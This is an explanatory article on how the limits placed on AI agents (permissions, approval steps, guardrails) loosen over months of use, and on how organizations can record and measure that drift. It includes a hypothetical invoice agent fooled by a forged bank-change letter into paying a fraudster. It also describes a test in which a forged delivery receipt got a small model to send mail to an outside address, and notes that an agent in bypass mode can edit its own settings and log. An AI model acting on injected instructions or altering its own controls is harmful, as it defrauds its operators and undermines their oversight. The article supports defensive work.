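# Detecting the Gradual Erosion of Safety Margins Around AI Agents Over Months of Use

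## How safety margins around AI agents erode

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, acting on other systems to read mail, edit files, run code or make payments. Organizations limit what their agents can do because agents make mistakes and outsiders can trick them. These limits tend to loosen over months of use. Someone grants an extra permission to get a job unstuck, waives a rule during a busy week, or turns off a confirmation step that people found tiresome. Together, these changes can leave little protection even if each one was reasonable.

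The *safety margin* around an agent is the set of limits and checks that prevent harm when the agent or a person makes a mistake. *Erosion* is the loss of this margin through many small changes whose combined effect no one decided to accept.

Suppose a wholesaler starts using an agent to process supplier invoices in January. The agent can read one shared mailbox and prepare entries in the accounting system. A clerk must approve every entry, including payments and changes to a supplier's bank details. Over the following months, these limits loosen.

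| Month | Change | Reason at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | The agent may read the finance drive | Staff keep the matching purchase orders there |
| March | The agent may send mail from the shared address | Suppliers wait days for routine answers |
| April | Payments under €500 go out without approval until the backlog clears | The clerk is two weeks behind |
| May | The agent may change and delete files on the whole drive | Setting rights folder by folder would delay a reorganization |
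| June | Changes to supplier records no longer wait for approval | The clerk has approved 900 in a row |

The backlog clears in May, but nobody switches the April rule back.

Now suppose a forger posing as a supplier writes to ask the company to use a new bank account, and the agent believes the letter. In January, the change would have waited in the clerk's queue until she phoned the supplier, so the mistake would have led only to a phone call. In July, the agent saves the new account number and pays eleven small invoices into it. It also answers the forger's next question with a statement from the finance drive and overwrites the file that held the true bank details. The agent makes the same error in both months, but in July the error does more damage, and nobody at the company ever decided to accept that risk.

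A *permission* is a right to perform an operation on a resource, such as reading a mailbox or deleting a file. The agent uses its permissions through a *credential*, the password, key or token that proves its identity to another system. Administrators often grant permissions in a named bundle called a *role*, so one click can add dozens. The agent's *reachable permissions* are all the operations it could perform now through its active credentials, its roles and the rights people have delegated to it, whether or not it performs them. An *excess permission* is a reachable permission that the agent's present work does not need. For example, the right to delete files became an excess permission as soon as the reorganization ended. An *approval prompt* asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Under *auto-approve*, the agent acts without asking. A *log* is a file to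 which a system adds a dated line for each event.

The wholesaler gave its agent more permissions in February, March and May. In April it granted an *exception*, an approved departure from a rule, meant to be limited in scope or time. In June it loosened a *guardrail*, a technical control that blocks, limits or holds an agent's action for approval. All of these changes are recorded in a settings page or an approval record, where someone could count them.

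The clerk's reviewing also changed, which no settings page shows. In January she opened the invoice behind every entry, but by June she only glanced at the amount before approving. This is *habituation*, a decline in a reviewer's scrutiny through repetition, without evidence that less scrutiny is needed. The prompt still appears and the log still records an approval, so the guardrail looks intact. Habituation also makes the evidence for the other changes unreliable, because her 900 approvals in a row may mean either that the agent made no errors or that she had stopped finding them.

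### Why the steps seldom reverse

When an agent lacks a permission, its job fails at once and somebody with a deadline asks an administrator to fix it. An unneeded permission causes no trouble until there is an incident, and whoever removes it takes a small risk, since a forgotten month-end job may need it. Administrators therefore get requests to loosen permissions every week but hardly ever get requests to tighten them.

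Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk, described the general form of this problem. Hazardous plants have several overlapping defenses so that no single failure causes a disaster. As a result, Rasmussen points out in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), a breach of one defense has "no immediate, visible effect". Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on shortcuts other people have taken elsewhere, which that person usually cannot see. In the payments example, each change was defensible only without the other. The manager who let small payments through in April could count on the clerk to check every new bank account. Whoever ended that check in June could count on a person to approve payments, but by then only the large ones.

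Engineers in the process industries call this problem "creeping change". Goff and Holroyd (2017), in *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*, define it as small, often unnoticed changes that can add up to a significant one without any hazard study, because each came so gradually. They cite the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 after leaked or overflowing fuel caught fire, killing 14. Fuel leaks had risen fourfold since 1983, to around 40 a year, but nobody had noticed because nobody had analyzed the trend. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, temporary trailers for maintenance crews increased the death toll. Crews had put trailers in that spot during shutdowns for 30 years, and no one had questioned it. The April exception at the wholesaler is a small example of creeping change.

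### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how sensible people reach such a point. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. NASA had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights for years. A presidential commission depicted managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct.

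In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how the supposed violations she examined in the archive turned out to comply with NASA's rules. After heavy O-ring damage in 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before each of that year's remaining flights. At NASA, a waiver was a signed and recorded document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review, but the commissioners took "waive" to mean "ignore".

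Vaughan reconstructed the decisions and saw the same sequence repeat from launch to launch. Engineers found damage, treated it as a possible sign of danger, analyzed it, and then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and the safe return of the next flight turned that standard into a precedent for flying with the same flaw. Over time they accepted more and more erosion of the rings, which Vaughan calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The engineers who opposed the last launch had helped write the earlier risk assessments. Vaughan uses the term *normalization of deviance* for the process by which people come to regard a departure from their own safety norms as normal, because it keeps happening and no disaster follows.

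The warnings looked much weaker at the time than they do in hindsight. Damage on one flight led to a fix, and several flights without damage then suggested that the fix had worked. Some damage had causes that seemed unlikely to recur, and once damage became frequent, it looked routine. NASA's formal review before each flight did not stop the erosion. Day-long arguments at the lowest level had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top, and the contradictory data had been left out. After the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, Vaughan, in *System Effects*, described the same pattern in NASA's handling of foam debris. The accident investigators also found that some of the improvements made after *Challenger* had not lasted.

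Someone auditing an AI agent for broken rules may find none. Each of the five changes at the wholesaler had a reason and could have been signed off. The problem is the combined effect of the approvals, which nobody reviews together.

It is less certain how widely the theory applies. *Challenger* and *Columbia* both ended in disaster, so they cannot show how many organizations drifted in the same way and came to no harm. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's theory to the companies that build AI. They concede that the full evidence for it exists only after the failure it predicts. NASA's engineers could also measure the damage to an O-ring after a flight, but an excess permission shows no wear for an agent's operators to measure.

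### Rasmussen's migration toward the boundary

Vaughan explains how people come to accept each step, and Rasmussen explains the direction of the steps. In his model, a working group can move freely within a space bounded by economic failure, unbearable workload, and unsafe work. People constantly vary how they do things, which Rasmussen likens to the Brownian movement of gas molecules. This variation would have no overall direction on its own, but people look for ways to reduce effort, and managers press them to cut costs. These pressures push the work away from the workload and economic boundaries, so it migrates toward the safety boundary.

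With agents, the two pressures are that approval prompts are tedious and that an agent saves little money if a person must watch everything it does. The model also implies that some changes will tighten limits, because people experiment, so a single month's changes are weak evidence of the trend.

Rasmussen supports his model with accident reports, including those on Bhopal, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. In the ferry case, people responsible for design, cargo, passengers and scheduling had each made local savings at different times, and none of them could see the whole. The model offers a way to think about such cases, but managers cannot use it to work out how fast the migration is or how far away the edge is.

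### Rehberger's application to AI

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI systems in an essay that Willison (2025) quoted at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that a language model's output is probabilistic, so the model will not always follow its instructions, especially when an attacker is involved, as in *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. Companies nevertheless let such output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time they become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

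This is an argument from analogy. Simon Willison, a software developer, introduced the essay by noting the lack of headline-grabbing cases in which prompt injection had done real economic harm. Rehberger's theory predicts few such cases before an accident, but there would also be few if the risk were small, so their absence does not show which explanation is right.

### Erosion or justified trust

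Loosening limits can be the right response when an agent improves. Checks that suited it in January may waste people's time by July, and prompts provide no protection if nobody reads them. Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary may be safer than insisting on an excessive margin, which pressure will wear down in unpredictable ways.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reviews every line that coding agents write for him, even in production software, because the agents have become more reliable. He compares this to using another team's image-resizing service, where one reads the documentation, tries it out, and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. Unlike that team, however, an agent has no reputation to lose. Willison, who had relayed Rehberger's warning five months earlier, sees "an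 element of the normalization of deviance" in his own habit.

Usage data are also mixed. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, auto-approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. In a text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets this as a shift in the style of oversight, away from approving each action beforehand. That is plausible for a programmer who sits and watches, but less reassuring for an agent that processes invoices overnight. The extra interruptions could also come from harder tasks.

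Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial way to tell learning from normalization. Changes that come from learning should follow new safety information, while changes that come from normalization should follow competitive events. Inside a single company, the nearest equivalent of a competitive event is a deadline or a backlog. The wholesaler looks poor by this test, since only the June change was based on anything the agent had done. Timing is not conclusive, though, because a rushed change may still be safe.

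By the more direct test, a change is erosion if no other checks compensate for the ones lost and nobody decided on the total change based on evidence. If other checks compensate, the safety margin has not shrunk. If a responsible person reviewed the total change and accepted a thinner margin, the decision may be bad, but someone is accountable for it and can revisit it.

The wholesaler fails on both counts. No one reviewed all five decisions together, and the April exception depended on a check that the wholesaler removed in June. The evidence for removing that check was also weaker than it looked. Even if the clerk had examined all 900 changes properly and found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as one in 300, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to requests like those 900, which may not have included any forgeries.

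The company could have kept the June setting and passed. In July, the head of finance could have reviewed all five changes together, tested the agent on a batch of forged letters, ended the April exception and withdrawn the right to delete files. The company could also have had a person phone the supplier before any money went to a new account. The agent would still update supplier records without asking anyone, but the forged letter would again lead only to a phone call.

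## Recording the starting point and every later change

The head of finance can review all five changes together only if someone has written them down in one place. The wholesaler has no such list. Its office software stores the rights to mail and files, its accounting system stores the payment rule, and the reason for the April exception is in a manager's email.

A company can build the list by identifying its agents and their owners, taking a dated snapshot of each agent's limits, recording every later change, and storing the record where neither the agents nor their operators can alter it.

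### Agents, owners and the first snapshot

Microsoft advises companies to give each agent its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose. The owner is responsible for the agent's limits, and reviewers need the written purpose to judge whether a permission is excessive. Department heads will forget some agents when asked for a list, so it helps to compare their lists with the applications that hold active tokens in the company's identity system.

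Each entry should also state whether the agent acts under its own identity, an employee's, or a mix of the two. Microsoft describes this as a question "that teams consistently fail to answer cleanly". After an incident, a team without a clear answer may know which tool the agent called but not who authorized the call. If several agents share one password, the team also cannot tell them apart or revoke one agent's access without revoking access for the rest.

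The owner takes the snapshot by copying every limit in force on one day: permissions, spending thresholds, the actions that wait for approval, and the model version. This snapshot becomes the *frozen baseline*, a dated reference level that changes only by a recorded decision. Without it, people tend to compare each month with the month before, and at the wholesaler that comparison never shows more than one new line.

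A settings page does not always match what the agent does. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it still created an email draft without asking. A flag in the technical record of the request marked approval as not required. Owners should try a few restricted actions on the day of the snapshot and record what happens.

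### Permissions granted, reachable and used

The snapshot needs three separate lists of permissions. Suppose the wholesaler had saved some work in January by letting the agent sign in as the clerk.

| List | Contents in January | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | Read the invoice mailbox; prepare accounting entries | The agent's setup page |
| Reachable | Both of those, plus the clerk's own mail, the finance and personnel drives, the customer database, the payment screen, and every folder that colleagues have shared with her | Her roles, group memberships and shared folders, and the agent's tokens |
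| Used | Read the invoice mailbox; prepare accounting entries | The activity log |

The agent inherited access to the personnel drive from the clerk, who got it years ago when she covered for a colleague. Nobody decided that the agent should have it. The second list also grows whenever she joins a new group, although no one has changed the agent's settings.

How much of the clerk's access an agent inherits depends on its credential. A token limited to one mailbox restricts the agent to that mailbox, even if it acts in her name, while her password or a signed-in browser lets it do nearly everything she can. ChatGPT's agent mode works through a remote browser, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set a permission policy for it. The agent opened Gmail there without asking for permission, although the same action required permission outside that browser.

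Owners should draw up each agent's reachable list across all systems, because separate reviews of each system miss combinations of access. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they give the agent a combination of abilities that nobody authorized.

None of the lists can replace another. Personnel files are missing from both the activity log and the setup page, but a forger who tricked the agent could still get at them. Measuring excess permissions starts with the gap between what an agent can reach and what it uses.

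### Settings in several places at once

Even for a single agent, the granted list may be spread over several files. Claude Code is a well-documented example. Anthropic describes four kinds of settings file:

| Settings file | Where it applies | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| User | All projects on one person's machine | That person |
| Shared project | Every copy of the project, once someone commits the file | Anyone who can change the project's code |
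| Local project | One person's copy of one project | That person, and Claude Code when it saves an approval |
| Organization | Every machine that receives it | Administrators |

If two files give different values for a simple setting, such as which model to use, the higher-ranking file wins, but lists of permissions are merged. Suppose a team's shared file holds 10 rules that let the agent act without asking, a developer's user file holds 8 others, and her local file holds 25 more. On her machine the agent applies all 43 rules, while a colleague who reads the project's history sees only the 10 in the shared file.

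Merging the files also makes a permission harder to revoke. Deleting it from the shared file changes nothing on a machine where another file repeats it. A prohibition is more dependable because Claude Code checks the prohibitions from all the files before any permission.

Claude Code writes a user's standing approvals to the local file and keeps that file out of version control, so it is the hardest one for colleagues to see.

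For one machine, the `/permissions` command provides most of a snapshot because, according to Anthropic, it lists every rule and the file each one comes from. The list does not cover everything the agent can do, since Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, including ones that display and search files, without any rule. To catch later changes, a company can use a ConfigChange hook, a command that runs when a settings file changes and can log or block the change. The hook does not run for organization settings that arrive from Anthropic's console or a device-management system. It also does not run for options that a user types when starting a session, because they apply only to that session and are not saved to a file.

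An administrator can avoid much of this by making the organization file the only source of permission rules. Every new rule then has to go through an administrator, who will get even more requests to loosen the rules.

### Permissions that outlast their reason

Recording a permission is of limited use if nobody can revoke it. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research systems and proposals that let users set permissions for agents. Only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others updated their rules from the user's past decisions and offered no way to undo the update.

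The commercial products generally did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was an exception. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and regained it when reopened. Users could remove the access permanently only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app. Vendors change these products often, so an owner should repeat the test on the current version.

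*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that carry information and access rights from one session to the next. It warns that a user's consent may run out while the agent keeps the access that came with it, usually with no mechanism to notice the mismatch. Of the 435 works coded, 72 dealt with the authority behind an agent's actions and 27 offered a way to roll back a change. These are counts of research papers, so they do not show how often permissions linger in commercial systems.

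An agent's memory can also loosen its limits. Ding and colleagues describe a case in which a user's preference for fast checkout builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirming a purchase, even though no administrator changed a setting. They also cite an audit of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorization. If an agent has long-term memory, the snapshot should include a copy of it.

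### The change record

Since the software may not flag a lapsed permission, the expiry date has to be in the record, and someone has to act on it. The wholesaler's April exception could have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 6 April |
| Agent | Invoice agent (owner: head of finance) |
| Old value | The clerk approves every payment |
| New value | Payments under €500 go out without approval |
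| Requester | Accounts clerk |
| Approver | Finance manager |
| Reason | The clerk is two weeks behind |
| Expiry date | 15 May, when the old rule returns unless the approver renews the exception |
| Model version | 4.1 |
| Relies on | The clerk checks every change to a supplier's bank details |

A system can use a calendar date, unlike the original "until the backlog clears", to trigger a reminder or, better, to switch the setting back automatically. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

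The model version belongs in the record because evidence about one version may not hold for the next. If the vendor had replaced the model in May, many of the clerk's 900 approvals would have been for a different model's work. The versions of outside tools belong in the record too, because a supplier can redefine a tool after the company has approved it.

The last field would have exposed the conflict between the April and June changes. Before ending the check on bank details, the approver could have searched the record for anything that relied on that check and found the payment exception, which was still in force.

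Platform logs supply only some of these fields. Anthropic's audit log for Enterprise customers has columns for the time, the actor, the event and the thing affected, but none for a reason or an expiry date. When someone changes a project's visibility, the log records the new value but not the old one. The requester and approver have to record the rest when they make the decision, because few people will remember months later why they approved something.

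Some changes will bypass this process. To find them, the owner can take a new snapshot each month and compare it with the frozen baseline plus all recorded changes. For Claude, Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes an interface that returns each organization's current settings, so a script can do part of this work.

### Keeping the record for long enough

Suppose the wholesaler waits until 31 December to review the year. A 90-day log would start in early October, and a 180-day log would start on 4 July. All five changes were in place by the end of June, so both logs would show a steady period with no loosening. A short log can also make a necessary permission look unused if the agent needs it only for the annual accounts.

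Default retention periods vary a good deal, even among one company's products. The periods below come from Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and from Anthropic's and Microsoft's audit log documentation.

| Record | Default retention |
|---|---|
| Claude activity feed, including administrative changes | 6 years |
| Transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' machines | 6 years, or the period the organization sets |
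| Inputs and outputs sent through Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days |
| Audit log download for Claude Enterprise | The past 180 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | 180 days |

The six-year feed includes only events that happen after an administrator switches it on, so Anthropic tells customers to set it up before employees get access.

How long Microsoft keeps audit records depends on the license and the type of record. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) lists a retention period of up to 365 days for customers with the more expensive E5 license. But *Control 3.1*, a compliance guide for financial firms, warns that records of changes to agents and their settings are kept for 180 days unless the customer creates a custom policy. When Topedia tested the log in February 2026, it recorded administrative changes only for agents built in Copilot Studio.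 The safest course is to make a harmless change and check that it appears in the log.

Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers (organizations that use an AI system) to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if they control those logs. This requirement was to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III of the act, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

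An agent that processes supplier invoices would probably fall outside that list. Even where the duty applies, a company that keeps logs for only six months will not be able to trace drift over a full year. It could keep the change record and snapshots for several years and delete the bulky activity logs sooner. Change records contain much less personal data than transcripts of an agent reading people's mail, so there are fewer privacy reasons to delete them.

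### Keeping the record out of reach

In Claude Code's bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments, the agent can write to its own settings folder without a permission prompt. Anthropic's sample hook for logging settings changes saves the log in the user's home folder. This is convenient for tracing problems, but both the developer and an agent running with the developer's rights can edit the log.

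The company should send each entry directly to a separate store that allows additions but not edits or deletions. Neither the agent nor its operators should have credentials that give them control of that store. A longer retention period does not provide this protection. *Control 1.7*, from the same compliance guide, makes this distinction for financial records, and one arrangement it accepts is cloud storage with a locked retention period.

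Anthropic also suggests saving a *hash* for each exported record. A hash is a short code computed from the record's contents, so any later edit produces a different code. The hashes should be stored separately from the records, since anyone who can rewrite both can hide an edit.

Protected storage cannot correct an entry that was misleading from the start. If the agent signs in as the clerk, the log will show its changes under her name. Giving the agent its own account prevents this. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* warns that processes Anthropic runs on a user's behalf can also appear under that user's name. To check for this, the owner has to ask the person named whether she made the change.

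## Measuring permissions that agents hold but no longer need

The snapshot gives the wholesaler a first count of excess permissions, but a single count does not show whether the number is growing or how long each permission has been idle. The count also combines permissions the agent once needed, which an expiry date would have removed, with permissions it never needed, which a narrower grant would have left out.

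Microsoft describes a typical case in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the agent only has to look for problems. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems too, which requires write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than the fixes require. The agent needs some of the new access for its added work, but the rest is excess from the first day. Microsoft also describes teams that give an agent an owner or administrator role to get a pilot running and never narrow it.

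Companies have had the same trouble with their employees' access for decades. In *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, a dissertation on identity and access management (IAM), Kern (2026) gives three reasons why access rules decay: people make mistakes when changing them, administrators grant more than was requested, and the organization changes while its rules stay the same. Because of the third, excess permissions can grow in a month when nobody changes a setting, as they did at the wholesaler when the reorganization ended.

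Kern and co-authors also interviewed IAM specialists about why companies leave excess permissions in place. Every company put uninterrupted work first, so the specialists left a permission alone when in doubt. Employees who change departments often keep some old tasks for a while, which gives everyone a reason to postpone the cleanup. The specialists also rarely know what a given permission does inside an application, and the department heads who know the job often don't understand the permission's name.

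### The CreepScope measures

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that separate these kinds of excess and account for how long each one lasts. It treats an agent's job as a sequence of steps and compares what the agent can reach at each step with what the step needs. A permission is a combination of tool, operation, resource and scope, so reading a folder and deleting files in it are two permissions. A step "needs" whatever the task justifies, whether or not the agent uses it.

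In slightly simplified notation, the measures rest on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The number of a step, from 1 to the last step, T |
| A(t) | The permissions the agent can reach just before it acts at step t |
| P(t) | The permissions that step t needs |
| R(t) | The permissions that step t or any later step needs; R(1) therefore covers the whole job |
| H(t) | The permissions that any step before t needed |
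| d(t) | How long step t lasts |
| w | A risk weight for each permission; w of a set is the sum of its members' weights |

The sign ∖ removes from the first set everything that is also in the second, ∩ keeps what both sets share, # counts the permissions in a set, and Σ adds up the results for all steps.

| Measure (name in the paper) | Formula | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Total excess (Capability-Step Exposure) | Σ #(A(t) ∖ P(t)) | Everything reachable that the current step does not need |
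| Left over (stale-after-use exposure) | Σ #((A(t) ∖ R(t)) ∩ H(t)) | Permissions that an earlier step needed and no remaining step needs |
| Never needed (never-required exposure) | Σ #(A(t) ∖ R(1)) | Permissions that no step of the job needs |
| Remaining at the end (Residual Privilege Debt) | #A(T+1) | Everything still reachable after the last step |
| Weighted excess (Privilege-Time Exposure) | Σ d(t) × w(A(t) ∖ P(t)) | Total excess, with each permission multiplied by its risk weight and by the time it lasted |

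One unit is one unneeded permission at one step. Subtracting the left-over and never-needed parts from the total leaves the permissions that the agent does not need now but will need later, usually because it received them early.

In the paper's worked example, an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step of this job needs one permission, and the result depends on how the company grants the permissions.

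| Granting policy | Reachable at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total excess | Left over | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | All three permissions at every step | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| On demand, never withdrawn | Read; read and configure; all three | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| For one step only | Read; configure; message | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting on demand halves the total, but only by removing the permissions that arrived early. The left-over part is 3 under both policies, and only expiry or revocation reduces it. If a company makes its agent ask for each permission when the need comes up but then lets the agent keep it, unneeded permissions accumulate just as they did before.

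### From steps to months

The same arithmetic works for longer periods if each step is a month. Suppose an agent gains one permission a month for six months and needs each one only in the month it arrives. Without revocation, the number of permissions it holds but no longer needs grows by one each month, for a total of 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 excess permission-months. If each grant lasts two months, the agent never holds more than one excess permission, and the total is 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5.

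The gap widens with time because, without revocation, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of months. After a year the totals are 66 and 11. The total never goes down, so if the company revokes every unneeded permission in month seven, it stays at 15 while the number of excess permissions drops from five to zero. A company should therefore plot the monthly number to see the trend, and use the total to compare agents or policies over the same period.

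The owner first has to decide what counts as one permission. The wholesaler's May change let the agent change and delete files on the whole finance drive. If the reorganization ended on 31 May and the owner counts the drive as a whole, those two rights add four excess permission-months by the end of July. If the drive has 30 folders and the owner counts each one separately, they add 120. Either rule works if the owner writes it into the frozen baseline and keeps to it.

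The weighted version distinguishes a right to delete files from a right to read a price list, which would otherwise count the same. With a weight of 5 for deleting files and 3 for changing them, the wholesaler's total for June and July is 16. The weights are a matter of judgment, and anyone who adjusts them after seeing the results can produce almost any trend. Yu and colleagues set their weights before looking at any results and treat the unweighted count as the main one.

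None of these numbers would have changed in April or June, when the wholesaler removed approval steps without granting a permission. They also wouldn't change when someone saves a rule that lets an agent skip a prompt, so those rules need a separate count.

### Testing the measures

To test the measures, Yu and colleagues wrote 12 workflows of four to seven steps, four each for storage, communication and cloud operations. They replayed every workflow under four granting policies, once normally and once with an attempt to misuse a left-over permission. This gives 96 cases. The actions were fixed in advance, so no language model took part. The averages for the normal runs were:

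| Granting policy | Total excess | Left over | Never needed | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the field, throughout | 117.33 | 13 | 91.33 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, throughout | 26 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| On demand, never withdrawn | 13 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| For one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results follow from the design. Each step needs one new permission, so a six-step workflow without revocation leaves 15 units, the same total as the six months above. Workflows of four, five and seven steps leave 6, 10 and 21, and the average of the four numbers is 13. The replay therefore shows that the software computes the formulas correctly and that the formulas distinguish the kinds of excess. It does not show how common the problem is in real companies, and the paper does not claim that it does.

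A small additional test did involve a model. Qwen2 7B, a small open-weight model, had to read, draft, send and archive messages in a simulated mail task. In half of the 24 runs, after the approved message had gone out, the model received a forged delivery receipt containing a request to send a second message to an outside address. It tried to send the second message all 12 times. It succeeded in the nine runs where it still had permission to send, and failed in the three where that permission had expired after the first message. It completed the required steps in all 24 runs.

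This shows how a leftover permission turns a model's mistake into a real action. But the repetitions under each policy gave identical results, so the test amounts to one observation of one model and one trick. The one-step policy also relied on the researchers knowing in advance what each step would need, which no company knows.

### Excess in 789 cloud applications

The best recent evidence from real systems concerns ordinary software. A *serverless* application consists of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. Developers list in a configuration file what the functions may do. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) analyzes 789 such applications for Amazon's cloud, with 1,293 functions, drawn from open-source projects on GitHub. Its tool traces every call to a cloud service in the code, looks up which permission the call requires, and compares the result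 with what the developers granted.

They found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. The size of the excess is less clear because the paper gives two sets of averages. In its introduction, the average application was granted 418.75 permissions and required 1.55, but in its results section the figures are 683.37 and 2.40. Dividing the study's totals by the number of functions gives about 416 and 1.5, so the introduction's figures may be averages per function.

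Both averages are much higher than what is typical. At the median, developers granted nine permissions where the code required one. The averages are so high because of *wildcards*, patterns that grant a whole family of operations, such as everything a storage service can do. The 184 applications with wildcards in their permissions had 2,878 permissions on average, and the other 605 had about 15, so less than a quarter of the applications held about 98% of the permissions in the sample. The applications with wildcards were only somewhat more likely to have any excess permissions (59.2%, against 44.1% of those without). Anyone who measures agents this way should report the number of wildcards separately, since a single wildcard can add enough permissions to hide every other change in the count.

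Shared rules had a similar effect on a smaller scale. In 699 of the applications, all functions used one common list of permissions. In one of these, a task manager, each of the five functions needed a single database operation. Because the common list allowed six operations, the functions held 30 permissions in total but needed only five, and the function that displays tasks could also delete them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta estimate that developers could remove 74% of the permissions under shared lists and 41% under separate ones. However, only 52 applications used separate lists alone, and their developers may have been more careful. Agents that share a role probably hold excess permissions for the same reason.

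In 93 applications, the functions had permission to perform operations that help an intruder gain further rights, but only 19 applications needed those operations.

The study looked at each application only once, so it shows that applications had excess permissions but not whether the excess grew over time. Developers may have granted all of the excess permissions on the first day.

### Studies that follow permissions over time

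Research on how agents' permissions change over months is scarce. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up over many sessions. Public code also provides little evidence. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for coding agents. Of these, 58% had not changed since they were added, and only 31 files declared permissions explicitly. Most records of permission changes are inside companies.

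*Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) analyzes such a record, a series of snapshots from one large organization's Microsoft Azure cloud. Non-human identities are the accounts that programs use, including agents. Parisel groups accounts that have identical permissions and tracks how they move from one set of permissions to another. In a "ratchet", an account that moves to a new set cannot return directly and has to pass through other sets first. In Parisel's example, an account can jump from Reader to Owner but can return to Reader only through a third role, Contributor. An auditor who checks the account while it is a Reader will rate it as low-risk, although it regularly becomes an Owner.

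Ratchets recurred across 18 separate observation windows, and those that Parisel detected early stayed stable later. This is good evidence that a single snapshot can miss something important. It is weaker evidence of erosion, because an account in a ratchet eventually returns to its lower level, and the definition requires a one-way move but not a rising total. The analysis also does not examine whether the accounts needed their permissions.

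Phone apps have a longer public history because each version of an app lists the permissions it requests. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025) summarizes two studies of Android apps. The first covered 237 apps over three years, and 90% of the changes in their permissions were additions. A growing share of the apps, 44.8%, also requested permissions they apparently did not use. In the second study, 49% of 14,000 apps requested more permissions in later versions.

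An app that gains permissions does not necessarily hold more than it needs. According to *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2016), Android's own list of permissions grew mainly to give apps access to new hardware features. An app that starts using a fingerprint reader, for example, needs a new permission. *Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications* (2021) found that apps became less intrusive in some respects as they matured, with fewer of them scanning the phone for other apps and fewer types of identifiers in use. That study covered only apps that developers were still updating, which may have been better maintained than the rest.

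Both the growth and the exceptions to it are plausible for agents, but unlike phone apps, agents can gain reach when somebody else changes a product. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the average number of tools per server rose from version to version, and that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. If a company has approved a whole server instead of individual tools, its agent may gain new abilities with an update.

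Wildcards and ready-made roles carry the same risk. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recall that in December 2021 Amazon accidentally gave a standard role for its support service the right to read stored files, when the service was supposed to see only descriptions of them. No customer had changed anything. Comparing role names would not reveal such a change, so the owner has to expand each role and wildcard into individual operations at every monthly snapshot.

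### Estimating what an agent needs

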